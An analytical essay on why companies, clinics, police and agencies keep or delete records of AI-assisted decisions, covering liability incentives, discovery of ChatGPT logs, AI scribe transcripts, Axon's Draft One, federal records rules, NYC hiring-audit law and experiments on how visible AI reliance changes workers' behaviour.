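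With these numbers, claims succeed three times as often with a log, so errors would have to fall by more than two-thirds before the log saved the insurer money. Even then, the insurer would value the log far less than its patients do. If errors fell to five, the insurer's expected cost would fall by $50,000 to $150,000, so it would not willingly spend more than $50,000 on a log that prevented $1.5 million of harm. Arlen and Kraakman similarly argue that companies that do monitor will still monitor too little if penalties are set at the level that is right for other purposes.

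In the last row, the insurer would switch to keeping the log. Leaving it off becomes the more expensive option once claims without a log succeed more than 18% of the time, so the insurer would switch even if courts were somewhat less harsh than in the table.

### What the example takes for granted

In the first row, the insurer pays a patient's whole loss when a legal claim succeeds and nothing otherwise. An actual insurer also pays lawyers and may lose customers. It loses money directly through some errors, such as approving an invalid insurance claim. These costs give it reasons unrelated to lawsuits to want a log. Most of the organizations that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed kept records to monitor or improve their systems.

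The second row is based on the uncertain assumptions that logging costs nothing, that it makes reviewers more careful, and that patients can obtain the log and will usually find it helpful. Hospital staff kept opening records improperly until someone emailed them, so the number of errors might stay at 20 if nobody reads the log. But patients in Florida abandoned more claims against hospitals that had electronic records, which suggests that better records sometimes clear the people whose work they document. If errors fell to 12 and fewer than one in six led to a successful claim, the log would save the insurer money.

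The type of liability also matters. Arlen and Kraakman are mainly concerned with deliberate wrongdoing, for which a company must pay however careful it was. They extend their conclusions to accidents only where the company is also liable regardless of care. Many lawsuits over AI errors will probably be for negligence instead, so the patient will have to show that somebody was careless. A log could help an insurer defend itself if its reviewers read the notes and phone surgeons, but it is a much greater risk to an insurer whose reviewers accept denials in nine seconds. The companies whose logs would be most useful to outsiders may therefore be the least willing to keep them.

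A company might also keep a log and avoid looking at it. Storing entries creates some risk, but a manager who reads them and finds a problem has to fix it or explain later why they did not. Arlen and Kraakman note that a broker who knows the firm is taping calls may still doubt that anyone will review the tapes. They argue that a company has trouble convincing staff that it will monitor them when they can see that monitoring would hurt the company.

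### The price of overruling the machine

The most direct evidence on whether a log helps the person suing comes from experiments with mock jurors. In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI system had missed it too, and in others the system had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed.

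Of the participants, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had caught it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. If every brain-bleed case went to trial and the damages were the same, a hospital could expect to pay about 46% more when the record showed an overruled warning.

However, participants judged a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake about as harshly as one who had worked without AI. For a hospital, a stored AI result is therefore on balance a disadvantage in the cases that reach court, because it hurts the defence when the AI was right and barely helps when the AI was wrong.

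In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to about 49%. In the lung cancer case, the change was small and could have been due to chance. A hospital that stores overrides therefore has a good reason to store the system's error rates too.

The percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts because these participants read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. The difference between the versions is more reliable than either percentage. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a good written reason for the override would have helped.

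All the participants saw a case in which the radiologist was wrong, as jurors in a missed-diagnosis suit usually will. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that look clear to the radiologist, and is right about five of them. Overruling it every time spares 95 patients a needless follow-up test, but no jury will hear about those patients. The other five may sue, and each will have a logged warning to show the jury. A radiologist who thinks mostly about lawsuits will therefore order all 100 tests.

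An earlier experiment suggests that the pressure depends on what the AI recommends. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. For a doctor who expects someone to read the log, the safest course looks to be following an AI that recommends standard care.

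### Twenty million chats

A log can help the other side in a lawsuit only if they can get it. The largest dispute over such access involves OpenAI, which the *New York Times*, other news organizations and authors are suing for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how people use it to produce text that they say copies their work. The case shows how American judges treat very large collections of AI records, though it concerns a provider and not decisions that a deployer made with AI.

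OpenAI normally erases a chat within about 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025, in a lawsuit between OpenAI and some publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order covered private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein left it standing in June, and the duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions.

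The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give logs to the opposing side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymized logs in full. The article says Wang found that OpenAI had not explained how this would endanger users' privacy when a court order already restricted who could see the logs. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample did not affect customers of ChatGPT's business and education versions, or companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

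OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had probably assumed it could control what the logs would reveal. A deployer might make the same assumption about its own log and expect to produce only the entry for the patient who sued.

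Stein considered users' privacy but gave it limited weight. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, a law firm's summary, explains that OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also relied on three safeguards: the court had cut the sample from billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and only the outside parties named in the protective order could see the sample.

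Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal, and put off deciding whether to penalize the company. The order for the journal shows that avoiding formal logs may not keep a company's reasoning out of court.

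A provider's copy of a company's prompts can become evidence in a lawsuit between other people, so even a blameless deployer has a reason to ask the provider to store nothing. The orders don't show that deployers lose more cases when they keep logs, since no deployer was on trial.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a lawyer

Suppose a manager at the insurer types, "Are we breaking the law by giving reviewers ten seconds per claim?" Attorney-client privilege will normally keep the question out of court if the manager sends it to the company's lawyer in confidence, but probably not if the manager sends it to a chatbot.

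In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a defendant could not withhold documents he had made with the chatbot Claude while preparing for his criminal case, because Claude is not a lawyer, its provider's terms did not promise confidentiality, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. The last reason leaves open how a court would treat an employee who used a chatbot at the request of the company's lawyers.

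A separate American rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In the same month as *Heppner*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan applied it in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to a woman who represented herself and used ChatGPT to work on her case. The judge treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not count as showing her work to the other side. The two rulings are hard to fully reconcile, but neither would help the insurer's manager much, because the manager asked the question in the ordinary course of business, with no lawsuit expected and no lawyer involved.

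Lawyers on both sides of lawsuits have begun to look for chatbot conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* review that found such conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since most evidence never becomes public. In one case, lawyers defending social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued over addiction. It included a question about his father's remark on a million-dollar settlement. A lawyer from the firm representing the teenager said the messages did not affect the outcome.

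Twelve cases are very few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, so a company that banned chatbots for this reason alone would be overreacting. But the privilege rules affect which questions are safe to ask. A responsible company should want somebody to ask the manager's question about ten-second reviews, even though a log of it could later show that the company knew of the problem.

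### Losing a record and never making one

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets American courts punish a company for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if the company was already under a legal hold, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and lost something that nobody can restore or replace.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury what happened. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if there is proof that the company meant to keep the information from its opponent. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

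After the games company Epic sued Google, Google left it largely to individual employees to decide which internal chats to preserve. Staff could switch off the chat history, and their messages then disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google, though nobody outside the jury can say how much the missing chats affected the verdict.

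The insurer's position under the rule depends mostly on timing:

| What the insurer did | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Deleted entries on schedule, before it expected any dispute | No penalty |
| Carelessly let the schedule run after a patient's lawyer wrote | An order to repair the harm, if the patient's case suffered |
| Deleted the nine-second acceptances so that the patient's lawyer could not use them | The jury may have to assume the worst, or the insurer may lose outright |
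| Never switched the log on | The rule does not apply, because nothing was lost |

Rule 37(e) leaves a serious gap because it punishes companies for losing records but does not require them to make any. It therefore doesn't create the 40% chance of a successful claim in the earlier example. A company that wants little evidence to exist is safest if it decides this before anyone has complained. The same timing protects a clinic that deletes an AI scribe's transcript as soon as the doctor signs the note, or a police force that discards the AI's draft of a report, unless another law requires them to keep it.

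Companies that would prefer not to keep logs still face some pressure to do so. Laws such as the European AI Act will require some logs, and a patient's lawyer can ask a jury why a careful insurer would install an AI system without recording what it did. But the jury may accept cost or privacy as a reason.

### What federal prosecutors will ask

Zero data retention falls into this gap because the company deletes nothing; its provider never stores the prompts and outputs. Many companies choose it for good reasons. A hospital may not want another firm to hold its patients' details, and nobody can steal data that the provider doesn't have. It affects only the provider's copy, so an insurer can use it and still keep a full decision log on its own computers.

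On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, in a memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche, for prosecutors evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crime, and a good one can persuade prosecutors to seek a lower penalty or bring no charge. The memorandum calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order of September requires, but Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary office tools.

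The memorandum tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and what people instructed, decided and did around it. Robinson reports that the memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

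The DOJ memorandum creates no new legal duty, so a company that keeps no AI logs does not violate it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its statement that it does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". Under the memorandum, whether a company kept logs matters only if federal prosecutors are already investigating it. The memorandum does not directly help a patient who sues the insurer over a knee operation.

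Companies still have a reason to think before they choose to store nothing. An insurer that uses zero data retention to protect patients can give prosecutors a good explanation if it keeps its own log. Without any other records, it would have to explain how it expected to find out if its system started breaking the law. Robinson considers it worth watching how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with a privacy law.

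The guidance is also meant to reduce the fear that a log will only produce evidence for the prosecution. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent a crime. Under the memorandum, which Smalley quotes, detection that leads to prompt repair and self-reporting can "strongly support" a finding that the programme worked. Weak controls also do not usually prove criminal intent. But deliberately not looking can count as intent for some offences, so a manager who keeps a log and avoids opening it may be in more legal danger than one who reads it.

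Arlen and Kraakman proposed a similar remedy. If a company did not have to pay for offences that occurred despite proper monitoring, monitoring could not raise its liability, and the perverse effect would disappear. They stop short of a full exemption because courts may not know what proper monitoring looks like, and because a company that never paid for harm would take on too much risky business. They instead favour high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report.

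Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, argue that where deterrence is already weak, lower penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable. Suppose a scheme would earn a company $3 million and carries a 40% chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $4 million, so the scheme isn't worth it. If a compliance programme with good logs raises the chance of detection to 50% but halves the penalty, the expected penalty falls to $2.5 million. The company can then keep excellent records, cooperate fully and still expect a $500,000 profit from the scheme.

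CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) makes the same case and recommends mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and properly audited reporting instead, because discounts let a company choose the most profitable response. Arlen and Kraakman's design partly answers this objection, because a company that did everything they ask would still face a penalty equal to the harm it caused divided by the chance of detection. A $1 million harm with a 50% chance of detection would cost it $2 million. In the invented scheme, a 50% discount would be safe only if the full penalty were more than $12 million. Whether rewards for good records deter misconduct therefore depends heavily on the size of the discounted penalty, and the memorandum does not set penalties.

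## Do deployers set up AI systems to leave less of a record?

If the argument about liability is right, some deployers will set up their AI systems to leave fewer records. Clinics and police forces have kept much less than their AI software produced, and US government agencies and New York employers have wide freedom to do something similar. Their motives are harder to establish, because a deployer worried about privacy or cost would usually choose the same settings as one worried about lawsuits. A supplier of police software made the clearest public statement that the aim was to avoid disclosure.

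### What happens to the conversation

An AI scribe that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded appointment can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs, according to *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

| Record | What it could show later | What usually happens to it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | What each person said, and in what tone | The clinic or supplier deletes it within weeks, or the clinic never receives it |
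| Transcript | The words, apart from transcription errors | The clinic deletes it once the doctor has finished the note |
| Draft note | What the software made of the conversation | Depends on the supplier and the clinic's settings |
| Final note | What the doctor approved | The clinic keeps it for years as part of the medical record |

Goodman and Morgan's "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 2025) makes the broadest claim about deletion. According to *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary of the article by the patient group IPCSG, most and perhaps all American institutions delete the scribes' transcripts, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. Hospitals haven't been publishing their policies, so Goodman and Morgan relied on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. These sources are reasonable evidence that deletion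 is common, but they can't support a percentage and may have missed hospitals that quietly keep their transcripts.

UCSF Health, in San Francisco, tells patients that it deletes audio recordings of their visits within 30 days, and Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs* describe a similar policy. UCSF also won't give patients a copy and generally forbids them to make their own recording. After a month, the doctor's note is therefore usually the main account of what anyone said.

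Goodman and Morgan give an invented example of what can be lost. A patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side". The area hurts to touch, and movement doesn't make the pain worse. The scribe reduces this to musculoskeletal back pain, with a plan for physiotherapy. The patient's words could point to shingles without a rash, but a second doctor who has only the note won't see them.

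Healthcare Dive describes a study in which graders scored notes from 11 commercial AI scribes below those of 18 clinicians on all ten measures of quality. Doctors are supposed to correct the scribes' drafts, but a hospital that has deleted its transcripts can't find out how often doctors missed a mistake.

### Lawsuits, privacy or cost?

People who advise clinics on legal risk openly recommend deletion as protection against lawsuits. In *Always On*, an article for the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, Byrne (2025) warns that even a small inconsistency between the audio and the note could undermine a defensible case, and sees "scant justification" for keeping the audio once the note is in the record. Jim Flynn, a health care lawyer, also warns that keeping too much creates a litigation risk (Epstein Becker Green, *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*).

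This advice doesn't show what deployers do, but it probably reaches the people who decide how long to keep transcripts. Goodman and Morgan report that these are typically risk-management committees led by hospital lawyers. Some of the people in the exam room also worry about liability. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) quotes a participant's fear that if the AI lists every complaint "and you didn’t address one, then you may be held liable".

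Despite fears of lawsuits, Healthcare Dive reports that no malpractice case tied to an AI scribe has become public so far. Such cases take years, though, and the tools are new.

Privacy is a serious alternative explanation for deleting recordings. A recording can capture a remark about an affair or a brother's drinking that a doctor would leave out of a note. In the study HTN describes, 98.1% of patients considered it very important to know who would have access to recordings. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) accept that prompt deletion protects privacy, but point out that if the audio is deleted immediately, nobody can check the transcript against it. They propose keeping the audio briefly for such checks, then keeping only a transcript in which codes replace the patient's identity.

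Deployers can also be sued over privacy. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital, which allegedly let its scribe supplier, Abridge, take recordings off site and use them to improve its products. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes another, which alleges that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A hospital lawyer who wants fewer recordings may be thinking of these suits rather than malpractice.

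Goodman and Morgan complain that some AI companies retain transcripts and audio, with identifying details removed, while the hospitals destroy theirs. This counts somewhat against privacy as the hospitals' only motive, because hospitals that cared only about privacy should object at least as strongly to suppliers keeping the data as to keeping it themselves. The evidence isn't decisive, since removing identifying details gives patients some protection and a hospital may have little say over a supplier's standard contract.

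Storage costs explain very little of why deployers keep less of a record. One health system used AI scribes for over 2.5 million appointments in a year. At 3,000 words per appointment, the transcripts would take up about 45 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Compressed audio of 20-minute appointments would need about 12 terabytes, which is still cheap for a hospital. The larger cost, which Foley & Lardner also mention, is reviewing all this material in an audit or a lawsuit, and that is hard to separate from the fear of litigation.

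Some clinics have reasons to keep more. McDermott, another law firm, lists training, quality control and evidence of aggressive behaviour by patients. Misrai and colleagues think a transcript could help defend a doctor whose reasoning followed the guidelines. But McDermott also warns that if a doctor puts off finishing a note, the transcript may become part of the patient's record by default, which would give the patient a right to see it. A clinic that wants to avoid this has a reason to delete transcripts early.

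A Washington state judge made it somewhat safer for clinics there to keep AI scribes' recordings of appointments. Gail Raphael had sued for access to the recording of a video appointment at which her doctor withdrew from her care. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that in August 2026 the judge found that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was exempt from the state law that lets patients see their health information. The American Medical Association had filed a brief supporting this result, and it also wants such recordings protected from discovery. The ruling covered patients' requests under the records law, so a patient who sues for malpractice may still be able to obtain any recording the clinic has kept.

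Goodman and Morgan propose laws that would shield transcripts from discovery, at least for a time. Researchers could use such a law to test how much liability matters. If a state passed one without changing its privacy rules, and its hospitals began keeping transcripts while hospitals in neighbouring states did not, fear of malpractice suits would be the most likely reason for the earlier deletions.

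### The police report's first draft

Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, also sells Draft One, a program that turns the cameras' audio into a draft police report. The officer fills in gaps, corrects errors, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and pastes it into the official report. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights advocacy group, reported from Axon's manuals and police agencies' public records that the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window.

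The final report survived, and a log showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. But the draft itself was not kept, so nobody could later tell the officer's words from the software's. Draft One does not process video. If a report described a threatening gesture, to use EFF's example, the officer might have seen it and typed it in, or the software might have guessed it from the audio. An officer challenged about the gesture in court could blame the software, and the defence would have no draft to check that claim against.

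Axon made this choice for its customers. In a recorded discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said that Axon did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, so they might have to hand over a stored draft if it contained a revealing mistake.

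This is much better evidence of motive than there is for the hospitals, because it comes from someone responsible for the product. It shows that Axon expected its customers to welcome a less complete record, but not that police departments had asked for one or bought Draft One for that reason.

Axon argues that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version of a report either. The comparison is partly fair, since police have not usually kept their drafts, but when an officer types a report alone, nobody needs the earlier versions to know who wrote it. The product manager also presented deletion as a way to avoid stray copies, and EFF notes that Axon has promoted its log as the main transparency measure. EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, so its broader claim that Axon set out to prevent accountability deserves some caution, but the product manager's statement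 doesn't depend on that claim.

Police departments also had some influence over the record. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required every AI-assisted report to carry a disclosure. When EFF asked for these reports, staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and told EFF they couldn't produce a list. Axon had internal data on which reports used Draft One, and exported it for a Colorado department that was struggling with a journalist's request.

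California has since passed a law, SB 524 (2025), that requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon's later user guide lists a draft-retention report, so the company has changed the product, most likely because of the law. The change suggests that Axon had been able to store drafts but chose not to.

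The new feature appears in a manual, but that doesn't show how many departments use it, and a department elsewhere may still see drafts as a nuisance. Utah also passed a law in 2025, but according to EFF, it requires only a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked the report for accuracy.

### When is a log a federal record?

US government agencies must decide whether AI material counts as a federal record. They may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but they don't need that approval to destroy other material.

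Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what happens to it, including whether staff rely on it in a decision, share it or save it in an agency system. The table applies the guidance to some common situations.

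| Situation | Likely status |
|---|---|
| An employee researches a topic with a chatbot, then drops the topic and never uses the answers | Not a record |
| An employee switches on the AI tool's audit trail only as a memory aid | Personal file, so not a record |
| An agency keeps a trail of everything staff do with AI but never acts on it | Not a record |
| The agency's security team extracts part of that trail to investigate an employee | Record |
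| An employee saves a prompt in an agency system and circulates it to colleagues | Record |

Under the third and fourth rows, a disposable log entry can become a federal record once an investigator opens it. If the agency deletes its log every 30 days and nobody suspects anything until day 40, the evidence will have been deleted without ever having been a record. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so an agency that expected a lawsuit would still have to preserve the log under a legal hold.

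The treatment of outside platforms leaves another gap. An agency has not necessarily "received" material that ChatGPT or Claude passively stores unless staff download it or otherwise capture it in an agency system. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether to tighten the rules for a benefit, reads the answer in a browser and writes the new policy that afternoon. The official relied on the answer, which favours treating it as a record. But the official never saved it, and the National Archives' list of likely records covers outputs that an agency has captured in its own system. The agency itself decides whether the answer is a record.

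Even AI material that qualifies as a record may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and does not need to meet legal or financial obligations, as soon as it is no longer useful. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An AI draft of a policy could easily count as intermediary, so the agency could keep only the finished policy.

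*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026, *Just Security*) argues that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) adds in a social media post that the public doesn't appear to have had a chance to comment on the policy.

The National Archives has a reasonable case. Officials have never had to preserve every rough note, and much of what people type into a chatbot is no more important than a rough note. The Federal Records Act still requires agencies to document their decisions properly, whatever tools they use. The guidance also suggests that an agency may require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they later have to justify the search.

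But a conversation with a chatbot can contain much more of the reasoning behind a decision than rough notes usually do. Some local governments have set a broader rule. King County, in Washington state, treats both prompts and outputs as public records if they relate to county business. In North Carolina, retention requirements apply to both prompts and AI output, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

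This evidence covers only what agencies are allowed to do. To show that the guidance changed their behaviour, a researcher would need to find agencies that shortened their retention periods or switched off audit trails after August 2026.

### Employers who judge their own case

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a record about the system as a whole rather than a log of individual decisions. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

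Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't see how much weight they give its score. Under the city's rules, a tool that produces a score is covered only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a CV 30% is covered, but would no longer be if it changed the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, even if its recruiters went on choosing much the same people.

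In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. Others may have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and kept the result to themselves. Wright and colleagues called the absence of a report "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these explains it.

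The published audits give some reason to suspect that employers disclose selectively. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rough warning line, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above it. An employer that published a ratio of 0.75 would give any rejected candidate's lawyer useful evidence, while the city's penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation, though violations can accumulate daily. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. It could also arise because the tools are good, or because employers dropped tools after bad audits, as the law's supporters would want.

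Official enforcement has done little to settle the matter. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Rejected candidates are also poorly placed to detect violations, since someone who never received a notice may not know that a tool scored them.

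## How do people use AI when their use is recorded?

Operators may rely on an AI system differently when someone else can see how much they rely on it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this with 450 American freelancers, hired through the online marketplace Upwork, who sorted blurred pictures with an AI's help. One later withdrew their data, leaving 449.

Each worker looked at 50 pictures and put each into one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". The AI then gave its own answer. If it disagreed, the worker could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's, but couldn't pick a third. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

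Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. In the first, the specialist saw only how many of a worker's final answers were correct. In the second, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group was the same as the second, except that Almog also told the workers that the specialist knew all the candidates had good track records. Workers in every group knew that the specialist had been instructed to judge who would be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same AI.

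| Estimated average | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible | Visible, with reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |

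Taken together, the two groups whose reliance was visible switched 14% less often than the first group, or about four fewer times per 100 pictures, which lowered their final accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. They gave up this accuracy even though the specialist could see it too and they knew the specialist was supposed to reward it.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible rejected more of its advice, but their extra caution was about as useful as rejecting advice at random. Almog tested whether they were singling out bad advice by randomly cancelling 14% of the switches to the AI's answer in the group whose reliance was hidden. After this adjustment, the AI's help raised the hidden group's accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 20.3 points for the visible group. Workers in the visible group also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

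### What the workers were afraid of

After the task, Almog let workers choose whether a sentence in the public feedback on their Upwork profile would describe them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgment. Confidence was chosen by 11.9% of the workers whose reliance on AI was hidden, compared with 25.8% of the others. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance on AI will look like a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

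This explanation is less certain than the main result. Before they chose, workers in the visible groups learned that their feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, and that heavy use might worry future employers. The warning itself may have made some of them afraid of this. Even after the warning, nearly half chose to be described as hard-working. A later questionnaire of 284 workers gives the explanation some support. They rated confidence as the least important trait to show employers in general but the most important in work involving AI.

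Almog expected the reassurance about track records to bring the third group partway back towards the first, but it made no detectable difference. Some workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and they said they tried to meet these by using the AI less.

The workers were probably right to expect a penalty. Almog rehired some of them and had 93 evaluators each score 20 colleagues out of 100. Evaluators were paid partly on the later accuracy of a colleague they were paired with, and giving a colleague a higher score made that pairing more likely. They therefore had good reason to care only about accuracy. On average, they added one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy but deducted 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching.

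At those rates, a worker who wants a high score should sometimes knowingly keep the worse answer. Suppose a worker thinks the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and their own has a 30% chance. Switching would add 0.3 correct answers on average, but evaluators would penalize the switch as much as 0.36 fewer correct answers.

The evaluators weren't necessarily prejudiced against AI. Workers can switch to the AI's answer only when it differs from their own, so people who are good at recognizing blurred pictures have fewer chances to switch. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably did better without help, and an evaluator might reasonably prefer that person. A manager who reads a decision log faces the same ambiguity, because a low override rate may mean that the operator trusts the AI or that the operator and the AI independently reach the same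 answers.

The experiment lasted about half an hour, and the workers had never dealt with the employer. The instructions drew attention to what the specialist would see, whereas office staff may forget that a log is running. Almog thinks the effect would be larger in ordinary workplaces, where nobody promises to judge people on accuracy alone. That is plausible, but a manager who has worked with someone for years has much better evidence of their judgment than a switching rate. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people relied on AI less when others could see it, even when making a good impression would earn them no money.

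These results cast some doubt on a remedy suggested by economic theory, which was to show managers the outcomes of decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Almog's specialist saw both and the distortion remained, but the specialist saw only totals. A log that linked each switch to its result might have reassured workers that sensible switches would count in their favour.

### When the log rewards use

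The claims reviewer in the earlier examples was under pressure to agree with the AI, while Almog's workers felt pressure to disagree, because they expected different reactions from the people reading their records. A reviewer who has heard how mock jurors treat doctors who overrule a correct AI may want the record to show that they almost always accepted its advice. A freelancer competing for work may want to look as if they hardly needed the AI's help.

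In Almog's mathematical model, accuracy falls whether evaluators penalize or reward reliance on AI. Ideally, a worker switches to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. If evaluators penalize reliance, the worker rejects some advice that would have helped, and if they reward it, the worker accepts some advice that is worse than their own first answer.

In 2026, pressure to use more AI gave rise to the term "tokenmaxxing", which means running up AI use to look good on a usage count. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and companies can easily count them because providers commonly charge by the token. Amazon withdrew an internal leaderboard of AI use, and employers later began capping AI spending.

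Suppose an engineer's useful work takes 2 million tokens a day. To climb a leaderboard, the engineer also has an AI agent summarize documents that nobody will read, which takes another 4 million. The engineer's recorded AI use and the bill for it have both tripled, but the engineer produces no more than before. This is metric gaming, and it costs more than most kinds because the employer pays for all the wasted tokens.

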